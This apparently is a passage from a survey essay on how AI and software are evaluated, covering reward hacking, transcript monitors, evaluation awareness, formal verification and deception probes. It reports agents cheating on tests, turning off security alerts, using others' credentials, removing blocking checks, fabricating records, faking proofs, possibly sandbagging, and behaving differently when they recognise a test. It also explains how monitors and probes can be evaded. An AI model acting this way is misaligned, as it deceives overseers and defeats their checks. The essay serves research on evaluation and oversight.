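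Evaluators can remove coding agents' opportunities to cheat. Hiding the tests cut cheating on ImpossibleBench to nearly zero, but it also lowered the models' scores on the original, honest tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored those scores and still prevented some kinds of cheating. Letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Thaman found that simple changes to the environment removed about 88% of exploits without reducing success on the tasks.

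Evaluators can also catch loopholes that nobody anticipated by reading the transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test. Thaman found an explicit rationale for the shortcut in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, often one that presented it as legitimate problem-solving. A reader looking for an open admission of cheating would miss many of these episodes and the 28% with no rationale. There are far too many transcripts for people to read, so evaluators often use another model as a monitor. In Zhong and colleagues' study, monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. One monitor accepted an agent's claim that it had contradicted its instructions for compatibility with older software.

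Inspecting a model's transcript has the same limitation as any other test. If developers penalise a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it may learn to cheat without writing it down. METR therefore credits OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A later model that showed much less misbehaviour would worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

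## Behaviour that differs between testing and use

Test results show how a system behaves under test conditions. It may behave differently in use simply because the conditions are different. A model that hides its misbehaviour from testers is an extreme case of this problem.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contains very little snow. Suppose the car makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 100 in snow and on one in 100,000 otherwise. If 0.1% of the test trips are snowy, the overall rate in testing is about two in 100,000. A driver who meets snow on half of all trips will see a rate of one in 200, which is 250 times as high, even though the car is the same and every test result was accurate.

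A tester who knows that snow matters can test the car in snow and weight the results by how often each driver meets it. Allowing for a condition that nobody has thought of is much harder. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an agent inside OpenAI that turned off security alerts. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include the monitoring system's notifications. A tester could not easily have thought to test for that interpretation in advance.

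### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety tests for language models are questionnaires. They describe a situation in a few sentences, ask the model what it would do or which action is right, and score the answer. In one question from a test called TrustLLM, the model is a babysitter who can either expose the child to something lethal or keep the child safe and follow the parents' instructions.

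Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers say little about what the same model will do as an agent. Reading a questionnaire as a measure of safety takes two assumptions. One is that behaviour carries over from the situations described to the many others that will arise. The other, which they think people neglect, is that a model's answers carry over to its actions once it is inside a scaffold, the software that feeds an agent information and turns its text into actions. They list four differences that the answers would have to survive:

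- A questionnaire gives the model a short description that points to the moral issue. An agent gets a long stream of messages and files, and has to notice the issue itself.
- A questionnaire usually offers a few fixed options. An agent builds its own plan out of small steps, each of which may look harmless.
- A questionnaire usually ends after one answer. An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts.
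- A scaffold adds memory and prompts the model to plan, which changes how it arrives at a decision.

In their example, a model answers a questionnaire about whether it will secretly copy itself, given that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow. The corresponding agent would see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade, with no request to decide anything.

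The most relevant evidence comes from studies that test the same model in conversation and as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents. In another study they cite, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Some of their other evidence is less relevant. For example, a model with tools answered 27.3% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools, but this shows a difference in what a model can do, not in what it is inclined to do.

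A questionnaire could still rank models usefully without matching an agent's actions exactly, if models that give better answers also tend to make safer agents. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure extraversion because the answers correlate with how people behave. None of the evidence above rules out a similar correlation for models, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that this evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. They also accept that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for a model that only chats. But they put the burden of proof on anyone who treats the scores as a measure of an agent's safety. That seems right, because without a demonstrated correlation we don't know what the scores imply about how an agent will act.

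They also propose a way to look for such a correlation, which resembles planting faults in mutation testing. Researchers train some models to have a known dangerous tendency, put them in various scaffolds and situations, and check whether the assessment identifies them. The assessment has failed if it misses these models and has some validity if it catches them, though perhaps not for models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

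### How wrong an estimate of risk can be

Srivastava's theorem puts a number on the problem with the car. It concerns black-box evaluation, in which the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. Suppose that a system does extra harm under some condition that the evaluator doesn't know about, and let

- e be the probability of the condition on a random test input,
- d be its probability on a random input in use,
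- L be the extra loss under the condition, on a scale from 0 to 1, and
- m be the number of random tests.

The risk in use is the average loss per input. For any method of estimating it from the tests, there is a system for which the average error is at least

(dL/4)(1 − e)ᵐ.

A simple version of the proof goes as follows:

1. Take two systems that behave identically except under the condition, where one is safe and the other causes extra loss L. Their risks in use differ by dL.
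2. All m tests miss the condition with probability (1 − e)ᵐ. When this happens, the two systems produce the same results, so the evaluator has no basis for giving them different estimates.
3. No single estimate can be close to both risks. If it is off by x for one system, it is off by at least dL − x for the other, so the two errors average at least dL/2.
4. Averaged over both systems, the error is therefore at least (dL/2)(1 − e)ᵐ, and for at least one of them it must be that large.

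This gives twice the published bound. The published bound is correct, but Srivastava loses a factor of two by first turning the estimate into a guess about which system is under test.

Suppose that the condition holds for one test input in 10,000 but for one in ten in use, and that it always causes the maximum loss, so e = 0.0001, d = 0.1 and L = 1:

| Random tests | Chance of meeting the condition at all | Srivastava's lower bound on the average error |
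|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.0226 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.0092 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.0012 |

If a system fails on 0.01% of test inputs but 10% of the time in use, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tests will probably see no failures. The zero-failure bound then puts the failure probability below 0.3%, which is true for the test inputs but not in use.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that an unsafe system could look like this, but Srivastava says it does not imply that typical models do. The theorem also assumes that the unsafe system gives no hint of the problem outside the condition. A real car that skids in snow may also handle badly in rain, which would give a tester a reason to look further.

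An evaluator who can choose the inputs is in a much better position. Srivastava proves a bound of (eL/4)(1 − me) for this case, which is 0.0000225 with the same numbers and 1,000 tests, about a thousandth of the other bound. The proof relies on harmful inputs being so scattered that no strategy finds them more often than random choice would. But such inputs are, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so they do little harm.

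Srivastava makes the stronger claim that a system could be harmful on every input in use while no evaluator with realistic computing power could tell it from a safe one. This claim rests on a standard but unproven cryptographic assumption. It also requires that someone who holds a secret supplies the inputs in use, and that the evaluator has no access to part of the mechanism. Such a system would be deliberate sabotage, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it from ordinary training.

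### What an evaluator cannot perceive

More tests eventually solve the problem in the table. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes a limit that remains even if the evaluator tries every input, because it comes from which distinctions the evaluator can draw.

An examiner who can tell red from green but sees all greens as the same will never discover that a candidate can distinguish ten shades of green, because the candidate can answer "green" every time. A candidate who can't tell red from green has to give the same answer to both, and will fail on one of them. Mahran proves a general form of this, assuming that an agent's reply to an input depends only on what the agent perceives of it. If each input has an acceptable answer, a candidate that makes at least all the evaluator's distinctions can pass every test the evaluator can grade. A candidate that can't distinguish two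 inputs that the evaluator can tell apart will fail if the evaluator tries both and no answer is right for both.

Passing a suitable test can therefore show that a model can draw certain distinctions, but not that it can draw no others. This matters for the argument that a model is safe because it cannot do something dangerous. A model that can draw all the distinctions a weaker model draws could in principle imitate it exactly, and then no evaluator who sees only behaviour could tell them apart. Mahran concludes that such a safety argument, if based only on behaviour, must assume that the model is cooperating. Treating failures as a sign of concealment would make things worse, because it would cast suspicion on honestly weak models and miss a model that passes by matching the evaluator to hide its strength.

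The theory covers telling inputs apart, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient. A program that only copies its input keeps every input distinct but can't do anything else with them. Mahran also proves only that a perfect imitation exists, not that a model could work it out, and an imperfect one may be detectable. So the result doesn't make it likely that any particular model is hiding an ability. However, Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats deliberate underperformance as possible, whether a person asks for it or the model chooses it.

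A model that kept up a perfect imitation after release would also be fairly harmless, as far as the evaluator could tell, because it would never visibly use its hidden ability. A model can behave differently in use only if it can tell that it is no longer being tested.

### How often models recognise a test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested evaluation awareness, and it can cast doubt on even very good results. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting. The share of test runs in which o3 withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the results.

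The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read what a model writes while it reasons, usually by using another model as the reader. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts even hedged remarks, such as "this might be a test", and scores confident ones higher. Reading the written reasoning misses any awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

Researchers can also look in the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. They record this activity on prompts from tests and from ordinary use, then train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the two apart. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the best probe for each of the six models was given one prompt of each kind and picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe may overstate awareness, though, because test prompts often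 differ from ordinary ones in topic and style, and it could be detecting those differences without the model recognising the test.

The two methods can disagree. Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less often than its predecessor did, according to Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a new model), quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Mentions then rose by about 30% in Claude Mythos Preview, according to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, but Anthropic attributed this more to extra refusals and how the model worded them than to a change in its reasoning about tests. Internal signs that Mythos Preview was considering whether it might be in a test appeared in about 29% of transcripts.

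Anthropic now has an investigator model examine the internal activity behind each transcript of its behavioural audits, and a judge model score the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the shares of transcripts that scored at least 6:

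| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures are not comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which required only that the model consider the possibility.

Models from other developers also recognise tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

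A model's awareness of being tested does not simply rise with its capability. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a smooth power law between a model's size and how well probes could detect this awareness, across four families of models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes within each family and found no smooth law. In some cases, larger models scored lower. One reason is that the signal moved from late layers of the network to early ones as models grew.

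The cues that models use to recognise tests may also change with scale. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) found that, among small open models, the smaller ones reacted to a prompt's format, while the larger ones often reasoned about its content. Among commercial models, OpenAI says that each generation detects tests better than the last. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did, even though the card describes recent Opus and Mythos models as more capable. Test awareness is generally increasing, but a model's capability doesn't determine it.

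### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model can recognise every test and still behave exactly as it would in use. Let aₜ and aᵤ be the shares of cases in tests and in use that a model takes to be a test. Let r₁ be its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test and r₀ its rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between testing and use, then

rate in tests − rate in use = (aₜ − aᵤ)(r₁ − r₀).

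Suppose a model classifies 40% of tests and 10% of real uses as likely tests. It misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies this way and in 5% of the others. It will then misbehave in 3.4% of tests and 4.6% of real uses. If it misbehaved at the same rate whether or not it classified a case as a likely test, the tests would accurately measure how often it misbehaves in real use, however many of them it recognised.

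Most published figures are estimates of aₜ. Anthropic's score of 6 or more also requires that awareness affected a choice, but cheema complains that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little information about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Comparing the runs in which a model noticed the test with the rest wouldn't settle this, because models tend to recognise the most extreme scenarios as tests, and they might behave differently in those scenarios anyway. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the model's awareness and keep the scenario the same.

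Anthropic suppressed patterns of internal activity linked to recognising tests in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the result quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour, to a rate above Claude Opus 4.5's but below Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Suppressing other patterns, or making random changes for comparison, had much smaller effects. The ordinary audit therefore probably made Opus 4.6 look somewhat better than it was, although the suppressed pattern may have done more than represent the idea of a test. Apollo Research, which also tested Opus 4.6, did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

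Another way to change a model's awareness of being tested is to tell it about the test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, and added a line at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%). This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, it clearly shows that a model can behave better when it knows about the test, and that this can change quickly between versions.

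Other studies found little or no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities that vary independently. Singh and Chaudhary changed the responses to about 71% of 200 prompts by cleaning up the wording and suppressing internal signs of test awareness. But they had chosen prompts that produced strong awareness, and a changed response is not necessarily a less safe one.

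Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in comparable cases from real use of the coding agent Codex. Infobae reports that every model did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Each model mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

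The likely reason is that the models misjudged what the test was for. A common kind of safety test hides malicious instructions in a document to see whether an agent will follow them, and a model that mistakes a genuine warning for such instructions will ignore it. Models that correctly worked out the test's purpose respected the warning 61.3% of the time, compared with only 22.8% for those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. These figures don't prove that the mistaken guess caused the failures, because the warnings that looked most like malicious instructions may also have been the hardest to judge. The test cases were also only approximately matched to real ones.

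Models that scored higher on the test still tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. An evaluator could therefore have used the test to choose between two models, but not to estimate how often either would ignore a warning.

### Making tests more like use

Developers are trying to reduce this problem by making tests more realistic. Anthropic starts some scenarios from transcripts of real work inside the company and gives them realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard. This lowers aₜ in the formula. The improvement may not last. OpenAI finds that an environment that looked realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Evaluators also can't easily check whether they have succeeded, because a model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them. Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently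 than its measurements show.

Developers can instead build tests from real use. In OpenAI's method, a new model rewrites the last answer in real conversations. This predicted most rates of unwanted behaviour well, and it also covers conditions that nobody thought to list. The method is weaker for agents, because the evaluator has to simulate the results of the new model's actions. Infobae reports that models can detect inconsistencies in those simulated results even when the conversation is real. Evaluators also can't learn from old conversations what people will ask of a model with new abilities.

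Tests can also be built from real failures. After incidents with an agent that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the agent and built tests from the failures it had observed. OpenAI says that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young ask for this kind of evidence, which connects test results with behaviour outside the test, but this is the developer's own account. Such tests cover only failures that have already happened, and finding new failures requires monitoring after release.

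OpenAI does adversarial testing by giving auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. Srivastava's main bound doesn't apply to this search, because the auditor chooses the inputs. But the search doesn't show how often a failure will occur in use, since the auditor looks for unusual situations and a model may recognise some of them as tests.

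## Proof, code analysis and inspection of a model's internals

A program's code determines how the program handles every input, including rare ones that tests may miss, so an evaluator who can read the code can reason about all inputs at once. Researchers can also inspect the internals of an AI model, but nobody yet knows how to reason about them as thoroughly.

### Code review and static analysis

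The simplest method is code review, in which a person reads the code. A reviewer of the cinema's ticket function can compare `age < 15` with the rule "15 or under" and see the mistake without thinking of a 15-year-old customer. But reviewers often miss mistakes. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a small study in which professional developers judged AI-written code correctly only 40% of the time. The figure rose to 84% when they first answered a tool's questions about tests on which several candidate programs gave different results.

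A static analyser is a tool that examines a program's text without running it. To cover every input, it usually ignores some detail. Suppose an analyser records only whether each whole number is negative, zero or positive, and has to check that a program never divides by zero:

- If the divisor is x² + 1, the analyser reasons that a square is never negative and that adding 1 makes it positive. It has proved the division safe for every x.
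- If the divisor is x² − x + 1 and x is positive, the analyser knows only that the program subtracts one positive number from another. The result could have any sign, so it raises an alarm. This is a false alarm, because x² − x is never negative for a whole number x.

An analysis that ignores detail in this way misses no fault of the kind it looks for, but it can raise false alarms (Donaldson, 2026, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*). Many commercial analysers deliberately skip some possibilities to reduce false alarms, so a clean report from one of them does not prove that the program has no such faults.

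### Formal verification

In formal verification, the programmer writes a precondition P, which describes the permitted inputs, and a postcondition Q, which the output has to satisfy. A tool then tries to prove that whenever P holds and the program C finishes, Q holds. Logicians write this as {P} C {Q}. For the ticket function, with only its age limit still wrong, the tool would work roughly like this:

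1. The postcondition includes the rule that anyone aged 15 or under pays 10.
2. The tool follows every branch with symbols in place of numbers, and finds that the price is 10 if age < 15 and either 20 or 18 otherwise.
3. It asks a solver whether any age is at most 15 but not below 15. The solver answers 15, which is a counterexample.
4. After the programmer changes the condition to `age <= 15`, no such age exists, so the rule holds for every customer.

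Loops are harder because the tool can't follow every possible number of repetitions. Someone usually has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, such as "the total is the sum of the items read so far".

Wayne's example in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* shows what this is like in practice. A function should return the item just before x in a list:

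```
function before(s, x):
    find the position i of the first x in s
    if there is none, return nothing
    otherwise return s[i - 1]
```

Positions start at 0, so if x comes first in the list, the function looks for an item at position −1, which doesn't exist. A tester finds this error only by trying a list that starts with x. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, reports the error without any test.

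Wayne then changed the function to return the last item when x comes first. His new specification required x to be first if the returned item r equals the last item, and otherwise to come right after the first r. Dafny warned that the list might be empty and so have no last item. This was a false alarm, because the specification uses the last item only when the function has found x, but Dafny needed a hint to verify that.

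The specification was also wrong. In the list [a, r, x, r], the item before x is r, which is also the last item, so the specification requires x to be first. No return value satisfies it for this list, so Dafny correctly rejected the program. Wayne noticed the reason only when he was checking his article. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strong, because a wrong program can meet it and the prover will report success.

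### What a proof does not establish

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, given certain assumptions about the environment and the tools. A fault can therefore survive if the specification is inadequate or if an assumption about the environment or the tools is false. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes faults that survived, or could have survived, for each of these reasons. AI coding agents wrote about 78,000 lines of verified security software, except for one small module written by a person. The prover confirmed all 49,280 statements that made up the proofs, but for much of the software these showed only that certain errors, such as reading outside an array, could not occur.

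In one encryption scheme, the agent encoded two bits at a time, which was right only for the smallest of the standard's settings. Tests with published answers for the larger settings exposed the mistake. In a program for secure connections, the agent swapped two of the values used to derive the encryption keys. The connection seemed to work until the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Nobody had specified the correct order, so the prover could not check it.

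The agent also cheated by telling the prover to assume some statements it could not prove and then reporting success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began marking many pieces of code as exempt from proof. Some exemptions are legitimate, so a human reviewer has to check them.

A proof's assumptions about the environment can fail even when the specification is right. Correct encryption code can leak a secret through the time it takes to run, which an ordinary specification doesn't cover. A proof that assumes the processor divides correctly would not have applied to a Pentium with the division flaw.

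CompCert is a compiler for the C language with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program, as long as the source program does nothing that C leaves undefined. *QED at Large* (2020) reports that Csmith, a tool that tests compilers with randomly generated programs, found 79 bugs in the GCC compiler and 202 in LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert.

CompCert's unverified parts have had bugs. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists one rarely used instruction that CompCert printed in the wrong order and two whose formal descriptions omitted the fact that they overwrite some of the processor's temporary storage. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) report that people have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the program that checks CompCert's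 proof. They think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally exploit such a bug.

Testing a verified program is therefore useful, because it can show that an assumption behind the proof is wrong. *Keel* (2026) ran its verified proof checker on about 64 million altered proofs without a crash, and found several bugs in a rival checker tested alongside it.

Proofs also take a lot of work to write and maintain. Donaldson reports that seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof. After its developers added one feature, proving the kernel correct again took around a person-year. AI is reducing this work. Philipp estimates that supervising an AI to produce a verified version of one encryption scheme took about six hours, while a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable version.

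In *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, Brucker asks whether you would rather board a new aircraft that engineers have proved correct but never flown, or one that has made over 1,000 successful test flights. The flights are weak evidence by aviation standards, since by the zero-failure bound the tested aircraft could still crash on 0.3% of its flights. Most people would probably choose it anyway, with good reason. Its flights tested the engines, wings and software together, while the proof for the other aircraft depends on assumptions about these parts that nobody has checked in the air. Brucker recommends proving the most critical components and testing the whole system.

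### Verified code with weak specifications

When an AI writes both the program and its specification, it can make the proof easier by writing a weaker specification. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) found gaps in the specifications of 8 out of 52 textbook algorithms, or 15.4%. It describes most of these specifications as weak, not empty. The one for a hash table, for example, covered what happens when the program successfully stores an item, but allowed the program to refuse every item even when there was room. The paper is probably being misquoted when 15% is given as the share of AI-written verified code whose specification is empty.

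Swamy and Lahiri found the gaps by trying to prove the right answer to a small example from the specification alone. For instance, the specification "the output is sorted and has the same items as the input" is enough to prove that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3]. The specification for Prim's algorithm, which connects a set of points using links with the smallest total length, was too weak to prove the right answer for three points. Swamy and Lahiri warn that they may have missed other gaps because the examples were so small.

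Other studies also find that weak specifications are much more common than empty ones. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 AI-written programs that a verifier had accepted. Only 104 (1.5%) had a specification that ruled out every input or allowed every output, but 23.6% had one that failed at least one test of whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. For example, one program had to return the shortest list from a collection, but its specification required a list of the right length without requiring that the list come from the collection. The models in this study are older than the leading models of 2026.

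Specifications can also often be missing entirely if the developers don't ask for them. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier system for writing verified code. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the system's programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. The example in the system's prompt had none either, so this is weak evidence of how models behave when asked for a full specification. The paper's own system required one, but 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two other benchmarks.

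Expert review doesn't reliably catch weak specifications. Lahiri gives the example of a program that should list the items two arrays have in common. Experts rated its specification "strong", but it only required every listed item to be in both arrays, so a program that always returned an empty list would have met it. Mutation testing can also help catch weak specifications. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes running a prover on 32 deliberately faulty versions of a program to check that it rejected them.

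Daneshvar, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests*, argue that coding benchmarks should require machine-checked proofs. Proofs would cover the inputs that tests miss, but benchmark designers would have to write specifications that are as trustworthy for every input as a good answer key.

### Rice's theorem

A general tool for checking programs would be very useful, but there is a limit to how general it can be. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, such as "it returns 0 for some input". If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof again relies on Turing's result about whether programs stop:

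1. Suppose that a program that never answers lacks the property, and let Q be a program that has it. (If a program that never answers has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.)
2. For any program M, write a program P that first runs M, ignores its output, and then does whatever Q does.
3. If M stops, P behaves like Q and has the property. If M never stops, P never answers and lacks it.
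4. A procedure that decided the property for every program would therefore decide whether M stops, which is impossible.

The theorem rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, so it is still possible to prove particular programs correct or safe. A tool can be right whenever it returns yes or no if it may also return "don't know". Programmers who get "don't know" can rewrite the program in a form that is easier to prove, for example by replacing a loop that might run forever with one that goes through a fixed list.

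*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) applies this distinction to AI agents. It proves a theorem about a gatekeeper that reads each program an agent writes and decides whether to let it run. Every approval needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If the rule is that a program must never perform a forbidden action, the gatekeeper can eventually confirm any violation by running the program until the forbidden action occurs. But no method can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

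One of Pérez-Acle's example programs checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is true. Another program searches for an approval of itself and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A method that never approves unsafe programs can't approve this one, so the program never performs the action and is therefore safe.

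A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for the whole period. However, no check that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. Pérez-Acle does not claim that real agents are unsafe. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases are adversarial rather than typical.

A gatekeeper can refuse any program that comes without a proof of its safety. This blocks some safe programs, but it also blocks the unsafe ones, provided that the proof checker works and the definition of safety covers everything people care about. *Keel* does this kind of checking for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel.

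### Proofs about neural networks

Rice's theorem is not the main obstacle to verifying a neural network. To choose one token, a language model performs a limited number of arithmetic operations and stops, so a procedure could in principle answer any precise question about that choice. The difficulty is the number of cases. (An agent that writes and runs programs of its own does bring the theorem back.)

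In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method for proving properties of neural networks, and applied it to 45 small networks from an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. One property they checked was that the network never reports "no conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. They proved several such properties and found counterexamples to others.

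Each network had 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. A hidden unit outputs 0 if its input is negative and passes the input on otherwise, so 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these two cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids examining most of them, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network. Later tools handle networks with millions of weights, while large language models have many billions. These tools usually check narrower properties, such as that no tiny change to a particular photograph changes the network's label for it.

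Understanding how a network works can make a proof shorter. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of very small networks, built like language models, that pick the largest of a few numbers. They used what they learned about how the networks worked internally to avoid checking every input separately. Nobody has come close to doing this for a whole modern language model.

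Larger proofs would still need a specification. The collision-avoidance networks receive five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so an engineer can define "directly ahead and approaching" precisely. Nobody can write a similar formula for "does not help anyone make a weapon". Whether a text helps depends on chemistry and on what the reader already knows and does next, none of which is part of the network. A developer could prove that a model never outputs a particular sentence, but the model could still express the same idea in other words.

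### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way around this problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in 2024. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

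This means checking the effects of a model's actions instead of the text it writes. If an AI controls part of a power grid, for example, engineers could model the grid and require that no line ever carries more than its rated load.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model for the most serious risks. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the threats people most fear involve systems, such as human biology, that are far too complex to model and measure with the precision a strong proof needs. This objection seems convincing for a general-purpose assistant whose users can ask about anything, but weaker for an AI that does a narrow job in a system engineers already model well. Even then, the proof applies to the real system only if the model is accurate, which can only be checked by observation.

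AI's progress since 2024 has been most obvious in writing proofs. Donaldson thinks the leading models of late 2025 brought a sudden, large improvement. A separate, conventional program can check a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL have funding from a British government agency for Keystone, which will use AI to build verified software for running language models. Such software could prevent some security faults, but verifying it does not establish that the model's answers are safe.

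### What a probe can show

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. One of their simplest tools is the linear probe, which researchers also use to look for test awareness. At a given layer, the model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

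Researchers choose the weights and the constant b so that examples of, say, deceptive answers get positive scores and honest ones get negative scores. Even if the probe separates the two sets well, the difference it has found may not be deception, and the model may not use it when it decides what to write. Researchers can check a probe in several ways:

- They try it on new examples with different topics and styles.
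- They train a similar probe on arbitrary labels. If that works equally well, the original probe's success means little.
- They change the model's activity along the direction that the probe measures and see whether its behaviour changes, much as Anthropic did when it suppressed signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6.
- They plant a known fault and see whether the probe finds it.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers inspected the internals of models they had trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared. Simple probes ranked a case of misbehaviour above a normal case more than 99% of the time. The researchers warned that the result might not hold for deception that arises naturally in training, because deliberately training in a fault may make it unusually easy to detect.

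Even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a model gives one deceptive answer in 10,000, and a probe catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. In a million answers, it will flag 95 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be right. An investigator can still examine the flagged answers more closely, which is much less work than examining all of them.

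Srivastava's limits on black-box evaluation do not apply to an evaluator with a good probe, but the evaluator has to test the probe on a finite set of labelled examples to know that it is good. Those tests have the same problems of selection, labelling and realism as any others. A probe that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence than a proof. The model may be deceptive in a way the probe was not designed to detect, or the developer may have trained the model against the probe until the probe stopped working.

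### Reading a model's written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal activity, but it can leave out what influenced the answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning referred to the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

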